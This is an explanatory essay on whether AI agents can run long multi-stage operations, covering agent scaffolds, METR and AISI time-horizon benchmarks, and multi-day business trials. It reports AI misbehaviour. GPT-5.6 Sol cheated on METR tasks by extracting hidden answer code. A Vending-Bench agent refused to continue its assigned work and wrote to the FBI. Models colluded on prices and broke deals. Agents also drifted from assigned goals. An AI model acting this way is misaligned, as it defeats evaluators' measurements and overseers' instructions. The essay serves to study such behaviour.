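# Can AI systems carry out long, multi-stage operations as the main actor?

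## What it means for an AI system to be the main actor

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it acts, sees the result and acts again. People give agents work ranging from sorting email to writing whole programs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sampled almost a million tool uses by its customers' agents for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) and found that nearly half were for software engineering.

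Most of that work is short. The harder case is an operation, which is a series of stages that serve one objective and in which later stages depend on what earlier ones found. An agent is the main actor in an operation if it chooses and carries out most of the steps between the setting of the goal and the result. The idea drew wide attention after Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in one campaign. Interpreting such a figure requires knowing how an agent works and what the investigators counted.

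### The loop and the software around it

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model then either writes a final message to the user or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the software runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the expanded prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a final message and control returns to the user.

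The scaffold (many engineers say "harness") is everything around the model in that description. It supplies the tools, stores state and decides when to call the model. Codex keeps its requests stateless, so the scaffold also has to send the conversation so far with each call. When an agent seems to remember what it did an hour ago, it is because the scaffold has included the text from that hour in the model's input.

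There is a ceiling on that text. The context window is the limited amount a model can take into account at once, its own output included, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Accuracy slips before the window is full, too. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, models recall details less reliably as the text gets longer. Engineers have a few ways round this:

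- The scaffold can replace a long history with a summary. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps design decisions and unsolved bugs and drops old tool output.
- The agent can write notes to a file outside the window and read them back later.
- The agent can give one part of the work to a subagent, which is another agent with its own empty window. A subagent may work through tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) and typically returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000.

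All of these lose information, and nobody knows at the time of writing a summary which detail will matter two days later.

### A database move in three days

Suppose a company wants to move its order database to a new server with different database software. On Monday at 9:00, an engineer gives an agent the objective, which is to move everything, lose no orders, and keep the shop offline for less than an hour.

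The agent first lists the tables and the programs that use them. It finds that a billing program nobody had mentioned writes to the database every night. At 15:00 it asks whether to move that program as well. The engineer says yes, and the agent plans the switch around the nightly billing run. It writes a conversion script and tries it on a copy of the data. The number of orders matches, but the monthly totals don't, because the dates in the oldest orders are in another format. The agent rewrites the script and starts again.

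The copying stops during the night. The agent finds that the connection closes after an hour, so it splits the data into batches that each take less than an hour to copy. It has kept a file on the state of each table, which lets it continue from the last complete one. By noon on Wednesday it has a rehearsed plan for the switch. It stops there because the company has put a decision gate at this point, where the operation waits for a person's approval. The engineer reads the plan for two hours, approves it at 14:00 and asks to keep the old server for another month. At 18:00 the shop is running on the new database.

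A multi-stage operation is a single operation, rather than a set of small jobs, because its stages depend on each other. METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do on their own, makes a similar distinction in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could do them in parallel. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before.

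### How long did it take?

It depends on the clock.

- A human expert would have needed, say, 80 hours for the agent's part.
- The agent's run lasted 57 hours, from Monday 9:00 to Wednesday 18:00. For most of that it was waiting for data to copy or for the engineer, and it was actively working for about 9.
- The longest stretch between human decisions was 47 hours, from Monday 15:00 to Wednesday 14:00.

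People, including some at the companies that build the models, often confuse the length of task a model can complete with how long it can work alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR for the finding that the model Claude Mythos Preview "could work for 'at least' 16 hours". METR's figure is a time horizon, which measures task difficulty by how long the task takes human experts. It is the task length at which METR expects a model to succeed at a given rate. METR explicitly rejects the reading that an agent can act alone for that long. It adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model might well finish a 16-hour task in an afternoon.

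The best data on the time between human decisions, though imperfect, comes from Anthropic's study of agent autonomy. It timed turns in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. At the 99.9th percentile, turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026, then shortened a little. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of that period, was nearly five hours of human work.

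Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. That may be right, but the gap is weak evidence for it because, as Anthropic points out, the two numbers measure different things. For example, a faster model finishes its turns sooner without being any less autonomous. Anthropic's internal figures are better evidence. Between August and December 2025, success on its staff's hardest tasks doubled while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, all of this evidence comes from interactive sessions, which are more or less designed to have a person at the keyboard.

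### Four behaviours, and what else could explain them

An observer with the complete log of the database move could look for four kinds of behaviour, but each has a more ordinary possible cause that would leave much the same log entries.

**Persistence** means that the agent resumes work after a failure or interruption, and that its later actions still serve the original objective and stay within its limits. Giving up early would count against an agent, as would goal drift, a gradual departure from the assigned objective during a long run.

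Two runs can look equally persistent when the model is responsible for one and the surrounding software, or scaffold, is responsible for the other, for example by restarting the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosting service in which both happen. If the scaffold crashes, a new copy starts, reads the automatic event log and resumes from the last event, without any decision by the model. If the separate environment where Claude runs its code fails, the scaffold passes the error to Claude, which decides whether to retry. The division of labour also varies between models. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up too early as it neared the limit of its context window, so they had the scaffold reset the context. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this habit, so the resets were no longer useful.

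**Using one stage's findings to choose the next.** The observer looks for a step that depends on a fact nobody knew at the start, such as the existence of the billing program. The clearest check is to repeat the move on a copy of the system without that program and see whether the agent's timetable changes.

To show that an AI system was the main actor, we have to rule out that a person was steering it. If the engineer's instructions had mentioned nightly billing jobs, much of the credit would move to the engineer. This concern is realistic, because when Anthropic looked at why people interrupt Claude Code, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. When the agent stopped on its own, 35% of the stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, which also gives the user a part in the planning. Readers therefore can't tell much about who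 did the planning from an account of a run that leaves out the human messages.

**Changing the means when blocked.** One route fails, and the agent picks another that fits the cause of the failure and still serves the objective. The rival here is a memorised routine. Smaller batches are standard advice for a copy that keeps breaking off, and a model has presumably met that advice many times in training. It could try them without any idea of what went wrong. In the example the agent first found out that the connection closes after an hour, which counts for something. A stronger test would vary the cause. If the disk were full, smaller batches wouldn't help, and an agent running through a routine would probably try them anyway. (Routines are fine as far as they go, and human experts live off them. They just give little reason to expect success against an unfamiliar obstacle.)

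Self-documentation means records that an agent writes during its work and that it, another agent or a person later uses to continue. A record counts only if one of them opens it and acts on it. If the agent had restarted the copy from the beginning on Monday night, its file on the state of each table would not have counted.

An AI system may keep orderly records only because a template requires them. InfoQ (2026) quotes a practitioner who credits the success of Anthropic's scaffold for long coding sessions to imposed structure: feature lists in a fixed format, compulsory tests and progress saved step by step. Tidy records from such a set-up are mostly evidence about the set-up. Claude organised more of its own record-keeping when it played Pokémon, although someone had still given it a place to write. Anthropic reports that without being prompted on how to structure its memory, the model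 drew up maps, tallies and notes on which attacks worked, then read them after each context reset and carried on. Deleting or falsifying the notes before a reset would show how much the later play depended on them.

The operation is real under any of these explanations, because the company wanted its database moved and it was moved. But the explanations matter for predicting what would happen with a different model or a plainer scaffold, and they make it harder to say who did the work. If a scaffold fixes the order of the stages, somebody planned that order in advance.

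### Persistence and goals

A log of an agent retrying all night isn't enough to tell whether the agent has goals of its own. The loop keeps running for as long as the model requests tools, and the scaffold keeps the assignment, or a summary of it, in the model's context. A model trained towards finishing tasks will tend to keep going under those conditions. A system whose own goals happened to coincide with the assignment would produce the same log.

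Whether an agent has a private goal is easiest to test when that goal and the assignment would lead it to act differently, such as when the engineer cancels the job halfway or has forbidden something needed to finish it. Even an agent that carried on regardless might only have learned in training to keep going too long. Whether it has a private goal may not matter much to the company, since an agent with no goals can still wreck a database by persisting.

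### Counting who did what

We still need a way to measure the agent's share of the work. Suppose the log of the database move contains 2,000 actions (commands, queries, file edits), 20 of them by the engineer. The engineer spent one hour writing the instructions and two hours reading the plan, while the agent actively worked for nine hours.

Suppose also that ten decisions significantly affected the outcome. People made six of them. They chose to leave the old system, picked the new one, and set the limit on downtime. Later they decided to include the billing program, chose when to make the switch, and decided to keep the old server for a month. The agent made the other four. It decided how to convert the dates, in what order to move the tables, how to get past the broken connection, and which checks would show that no orders were missing.

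| What one counts | Agent | People | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1,980 | 20 | 99% |
| Working time, with the agent's part at human speed | 80 hours | 3 hours | 96% |
| Working time by the clock | 9 hours | 3 hours | 75% |
| Consequential decisions after the goal was set | 4 | 3 | 57% |
| Consequential decisions, goal included | 4 | 6 | 40% |

Counting actions can overstate the agent's role, because splitting one command into five raises its share and changes nothing else. Measuring clock time understates its role because it works fast. Counting decisions comes closest to what "primary actor" means, but somebody has to judge which decisions were consequential and which were part of setting the goal. The definition above covers only what happens once the goal is in place, so the agent is the primary actor in this example by four decisions to three. It would not be if one decision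 were reclassified. Anthropic's estimate for the espionage campaign is based on tempo, request volumes and patterns of activity, so it belongs nearer the top of the table than the bottom.

Real usage shows a similar split. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to identify the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) and 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). Each prompt set off around ten actions. Either party could be called the main actor in such a session. The sample excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity, and where agents probably decide the most.

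The number of actions a person approves is a poor measure of how much they decided. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve every action, and someone who approves two hundred of them may not have made any decisions. Anthropic's autonomy study found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers, so they seem to have watched it more closely.

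Another option is to grade whole tasks instead of counting. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a scale from 0 to 5 for the AI's role in AI R&D. At 3, the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves. At 5, it needs little or no human involvement. Level 4 is a fair match for "primary actor".

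Anthropic has applied the scale to its own research and development. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* reports that in August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work, collaborated on more than 90% and was fully autonomous in none of it. The headline uses the first figure, but it could have used either of the others. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude examined how staff had carried out some 15,000 sampled tasks, and separate Claude models assigned the levels, so the grades come, in a sense, from an interested party. The lack of fully autonomous work is consistent with the industry-wide description in the *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute. Agents write code and run experiments, and in some projects propose and test their own ideas, while people still set the research priorities and judge which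 results to pursue.

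## Benchmarks that measure the length of task a model can finish

In real projects people constantly intervene, which makes it hard to say how much of the result is the agent's. In a benchmark, somebody writes the task in advance, the agent gets the instructions and a computer, and nobody corrects it before the run ends. If it succeeds, there is little doubt that the agent did the work. The open question is how long a task it can finish.

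The usual measure of a task's length is the time a human needs to finish it, which METR proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR had noticed that agents seemed to have the skills for most single steps but struggled to carry out many in sequence. It found that the time an expert takes on a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

### From human hours to a time horizon

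METR takes tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a success criterion that a program can check. It pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

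To test the model, METR then picks a scaffold, adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the agent six times on each task in a larger set, with a limit on tokens and time. METR uses software and people to look for runs in which the agent may have exploited a flaw in the test, and several reviewers decide how to score those runs. The process involves about a thousand runs and takes at least a week or two.

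METR then fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that starts near 100% success for very short tasks and falls towards 0% for very long ones:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k\,\log_2(h/t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a task takes a human expert, $p(t)$ is the model's chance of success, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon and $k$ is the steepness of the curve. Because of the logarithm, every doubling of task length has the same effect on the odds of success, whether from 5 to 10 minutes or from 5 to 10 hours.

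For example, a model might have a horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A 30-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −1.2 and the model succeeds about 77% of the time. It succeeds about 23% of the time on an 8-hour task, which is two doublings longer than the horizon. The model's 80% horizon is roughly 24 minutes, where the curve crosses 80%.

So the same model has a horizon of two hours or of 24 minutes, depending on how reliable it needs to be. The shorter figure is more relevant to an operation in which nobody checks the result, and even at that length the model fails one task in five. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the estimate.

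### A constant chance of failure

The logistic curve describes the results but doesn't explain them. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model, in which an agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute the task would take a human. The probability of success then falls exponentially with task length, as $p(t) = 2^{-t/h}$, where $t$ is the time the task would take a human and $h$ is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord found that this model fitted METR's early data well.

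For a model with a 50% horizon of 2 hours, the two curves compare like this:

| Human time for the task | Logistic curve (slope 0.6) | Constant risk |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 77% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 65% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 16 hours | 14% | 0.4% |

They are close for short tasks and very far apart for long ones. The long tasks are the ones that matter for multi-stage operations, and METR has the fewest of those.

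A constant risk of failure is an appealing assumption because it has an obvious mechanism. Suppose a task is a chain of independent steps, and failing any step fails the whole task. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 32-step chain with probability 0.9³², or about 3%. At 98% per step, the probability is about 52%. Small gains in reliability therefore bring large gains in length. If the agent improves from 98% to 99% per step, the chain it can finish half the time grows from 34 steps to 69.

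This arithmetic is right only if a failed step is final, and often it isn't. In the database move, the first conversion script got the old dates wrong and the first copy broke off during the night, but the move still succeeded. Suppose an agent notices every failed step and retries it once. A step that works 90% of the time then works 99% of the time, and the chain of 32 steps succeeds 72% of the time instead of 3%. If the agent notices only four in five of its failures, the chain succeeds 40% of the time.

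So a lot depends on whether the agent checks its work, and on what it checks. In the database move, the number of orders matched after the first conversion, but the dates were wrong. An agent that checked only the number of orders would have carried the wrong dates into every later stage.

Retrying also helps only if the second attempt has an independent chance of success. An agent that has misunderstood a task will probably misunderstand it again, and METR's results for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, suggest that this is common. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours on METR's original tasks. In six runs at each task of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin flip, all six would have had the same result on about 3% of tasks, rather than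 about two thirds. Most of GPT-5's failures were apparently due to something about the particular task, so running it again wouldn't have helped much.

Another problem with constant risk is that human time isn't a very even measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve than METR's. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, the tasks hardly got harder for the models. If the risk per minute were constant, a model that solves 95% of two-minute tasks should solve fewer than half of the thirty-minute ones.

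I would keep the half-life despite these objections, but it is a rule of thumb for averages over many tasks. It can't determine whether an agent will complete a particular 32-step operation.

### The trend, and the shortage of long tasks

METR's first results, in March 2025, showed the 50% horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated. These are some of the horizons from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, with a later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*:

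| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The growth rate of the task length models can finish depends on the start date and the tasks used. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days with the old tasks and 131 with the new ones. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days with the new tasks. Doubling every seven months means growing about threefold in a year, while doubling every 89 days means about seventeenfold.

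The choice of tasks also affects the horizons measured for individual models. When METR changed the task set, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

Because of Fithian's flat stretch, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. Some of the growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was therefore easier to achieve. Growth since then has been at least as fast, even though it took place above 30 minutes, where gains are harder.

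The human times are a weaker point, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but affected the horizons more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28 to 47%.

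The trend is more reliable than the horizons themselves. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, so are all the horizons, and the line on the chart shifts but keeps its slope. Only an error that varies with task length can change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger people may have done the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should. Real growth would then be faster than the chart shows, but outsiders can't test this without more data from METR.

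By early 2026 the models were also solving nearly every task, even in the enlarged set, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). A horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, so estimating it requires failures. When a model solves nearly everything, the curve crosses 50% somewhere beyond the longest task, and a handful of runs determines where. This is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. That lower bound reflects the limit of the tasks as much as anything about the model.

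In June, METR (2026) tested the next model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not find an upper limit on the length of task the model can finish. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. METR considered the results consistent with a model roughly on trend, and a little extra information from Anthropic supported that reading. Without an upper limit, however, the results can't rule out that the model is well above the trend.

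### One model with three horizons

Later in June, METR ran into a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same scaffold. By cheating METR means that a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon then depended on what METR did with those runs:

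| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

None of these is a good estimate, and METR doesn't treat any of them as one. Counting the runs as failures is too harsh if the model could have solved some of the tasks honestly. Leaving them out removes all data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do, since an agent that finds the answer to a 20-hour task has completed a much shorter one.

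The first treatment seems the most sensible for judging whether an agent can carry out a long operation, because an engineer who asks for a database move and gets a falsified test report doesn't have the new database they asked for. However, an agent that finds a way around an obstacle that its designers had missed shows some of the resourcefulness an operation needs, even though it goes outside the limits of the assignment. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so part of the problem may lie with the test.

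In the end, METR concluded from benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the other leading models. That is a reasonable way to judge one model, but because the judgment relied partly on the trend, the model can't also be used as new evidence for it.

### The update of November 2026

METR published new measurements on 20 November in a post whose full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results for public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. The new task set includes more open-ended work and some tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

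The headline result is that recent models, among them OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, takes this from The Information and gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth in a year. The old and new measurements seem to fit together. If a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches 40 hours in August. (The February figure could be off by a factor of several, so this isn't much of a test.)

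The 16-hour limit no longer applies with the longer tasks. The problem with human times has got worse, though, because most of those in the new set are estimates. To get one data point by timing three people on a week-long task, METR has to pay for three weeks of expert work. "About a working week" is best read as a rough figure, and the growth rate as the firmer of the two results.

### Time horizons for cyber tasks

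The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has applied the same idea to security work. Its tasks are separate exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses in a test system. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses an 80% success rate, which makes its horizons look short next to METR's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, which would correspond to about 80 minutes at 50% if the slope were like the one in the worked example above.

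In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which came later, were both well above the trend. AISI couldn't tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

All these figures come from runs capped at 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI chose the cap so that it could compare models over time. The cap is low compared with AISI's tests on simulated networks, where runs use up to 100 million tokens and results would probably still improve with more. Without the cap, the newest models solve so many of the short exercises that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did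 the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI lifted the cap.

Because the cap fixes the token budget, a model that needs fewer tokens for the same task will score higher, even if it could do nothing new with an unlimited budget. Some of the growth AISI measured may therefore come from models using fewer tokens. That is still real progress, since it makes an operation cheaper to run, but it's different from being able to solve harder problems.

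AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data, again at 80% success and since late 2024. The two organisations use different tasks and partly different models, so the agreement is good evidence that the rapid growth isn't specific to one test. It is weaker evidence about very long tasks, because both task sets had few of them and relied mostly on estimates of how long they take.

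### What a time horizon leaves out

An agent with a long horizon may never have run for long, because the horizon doesn't measure running time. The agent might finish a task that takes a person 40 hours in a day. That wouldn't show whether it could keep an operation going for a week in which it had to wait for other people, lost its context several times and needed to notice that circumstances had changed.

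METR also excludes work that splits into independent pieces, like the thousand maths problems, but real operations often include such work. Suppose a company wants to check 5,000 contracts for an outdated clause and then renegotiate the ten worst. Reading the contracts would take a person months, but an agent with a one-hour horizon could do it because no single contract takes long. Renegotiating is harder for an agent, although it involves far fewer documents. A horizon can therefore underrate what an agent can do in an operation with many independent parts, and give little information about the stage where it would get stuck.

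A model with an 8-hour horizon can't necessarily replace a day of an experienced employee's work. The professionals METR uses for comparison start each task without knowing the system, like a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knew it would often be much quicker. Horizons also vary a lot by field, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. METR's own tasks are cleaner than most real work, with clear instructions and no colleagues to deal with.

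The largest gap is probably judgement. Most of METR's tasks have a predefined standard of success that a program can check, but the November update included a few that don't. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its researchers, and Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of them useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. According to Faisal, Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". There are too few tasks of this kind to estimate a doubling time for this progress.

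METR saw a similar weakness in Claude Mythos 5 in June. The model had solved previously unsolved software problems, but on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. In the database move, the equivalent choice was to compare the monthly totals as well as the number of orders.

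## Trials in which agents run businesses, software projects and research for days

Most benchmark tasks end within hours, when a program scores the result. A few organisations have given agents work that lasts for days, or for a simulated year, so that an early mistake can cause trouble much later. Such trials are expensive, so a model usually gets between one and five runs, and small differences in score mean little. The logs tend to be more useful than the scores because they show how a run that started well later failed.

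### From a late delivery to the FBI

Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by having them run businesses, released a simulation called Vending-Bench in 2025. The agent starts with $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and sends a subagent to fill the machine. These tasks are easy to do once but hard to keep doing for months.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the first round, averaged about $2,200 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But every model had runs that fell apart. Andon's founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, described one of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's in their paper on the benchmark:

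1. A supplier's email gave a delivery date. When that date came, the agent treated the goods as delivered, although they only arrived later in the day.
2. It told the subagent to fill the machine. The command failed, because there was nothing in storage yet.
3. The agent didn't check the storage again. It concluded that the business had failed and "closed" it, which the simulation doesn't allow.
4. The $2 fee kept leaving the account. Since the agent had recorded the business as closed, it classed the fee as a crime and wrote to the FBI.
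5. The scaffold told it to continue its mission. It refused, on the grounds that the business was dead and the matter was now one for law enforcement.

The first error was small, and checking the storage that evening would have fixed it. Each later step more or less followed from the one before. The agent explained away both the failed command and the continuing fee, which were evidence that it had misunderstood the situation.

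Other runs failed because the agent kept repeating itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of cheating it and sent repeated legal threats, with deadlines that shrank to one second. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the context window filled up, so running out of context probably wasn't the main cause.

### Newer models in the same business

The second version of the simulation is harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, it adds dishonest suppliers, late or missing deliveries and customers who want refunds, and the score is the bank balance after a simulated year, averaged over five runs. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and that the scaffold keeps only about 69,000 tokens of them in the model's context.

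Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000 and Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500, Futurism reports. In a later test, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 ran competing simulated vending machines on the same street, and Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at $11,182. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models agreed on prices by email, and that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Newer models don't always do better; Claude Fable 5 underperformed when Andon Labs tested it, according to Distill Intelligence.

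Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year. The best of these balances is less than a fifth of that, although competition for customers makes the comparison rough. When Andon Labs released the second version, it said that models were getting better at staying coherent and that the remaining gap came from analysis, such as working out what sells and at what price. The bank balance alone can't confirm this, because an agent that planned badly could end with the same balance as one that planned well but kept forgetting orders.

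### Shops with real customers

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The model chose products, set prices and answered customers, while Andon's staff did the physical work.

The shop lost money. By Anthropic's account, the agent passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and customers repeatedly talked it into giving discounts.

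The agent also lost track of what was real. At the end of March it referred to a restocking conversation with an Andon employee who didn't exist. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another supplier. The next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Unlike the agent in the vending machine run, it recovered, after it noticed that the date was 1 April and wrongly decided that it had been altered as a joke.

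Anthropic continued the project with Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, better tools and a second agent as chief executive, and the weeks with losses mostly disappeared. Some of the improvement came from changes other than the new models. Anthropic thought one of the most useful was a procedure that made the agent look up costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. The chief executive helped less, and approved most of the requests for lenient treatment it received.

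By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the agents make all business decisions, and people help with ordering and restocking for a fee when an agent asks. The agents are clearly the main actors if one counts decisions. But the businesses are very small, a bad week loses little money, and friendly customers report the mistakes.

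### Whether errors lead to more errors

In the vending machine run, one wrong assumption led to the next. It is hard to tell from a business simulation whether this happens in general, because bad planning and bad luck also lose money. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2025) gave models a task that requires no planning. The model gets a list of words, each with a number. On every turn, the prompt names some of the words, and the model adds their numbers to a running total. Because the model is given all the knowledge and the entire plan, any mistake is a failure of execution.

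Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on, even in models that made almost no mistakes at the start. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues gave a model a record in which a chosen share of its earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy on a later turn. The more errors the record contained, the more likely the model was to make another, and this was also true of larger models.

This makes long runs worse than a constant risk of failure would suggest. Suppose an agent gets 1% of steps wrong while its history contains no errors, and 5% once it contains one. Over 100 steps it makes about 2.5 errors on average, compared with 1 at a constant 1% error rate. Over 1,000 steps it makes about 46, compared with 10.

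Asking the models to check their own work didn't fully solve the problem. It also used up the context window faster, and models that already reasoned at length tended to overthink. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked much better. But as Sinha and colleagues point out, this is possible because each turn of their task needs only the latest total, which is true of few operations.

Having models write out their reasoning before they answer helped most. Models that did this performed about as well after a history full of errors as after a clean one. They could also complete far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 managed over 1,000 and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432. The leading models of 2026 all reason this way, so the simple form of the effect has probably become much weaker.

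### Keeping to a goal under pressure

An agent can carry out every step correctly and still end up working towards a different goal from the one it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured this with a simulated investment fund. The model manages the portfolio and has one goal, such as keeping the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in as low as possible. It then receives news articles and emails that contain arguments for pursuing profit, but no instruction to change its goal.

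The score compares an agent's runs with and without pressure. If it puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2. All four models drifted. When the instructions plainly stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Telling the model that the assigned goal was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case. With that wording, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

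Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only the older GPT-4o-mini, which they kept for comparison, drifted beyond small fluctuations over 30 simulated quarters.

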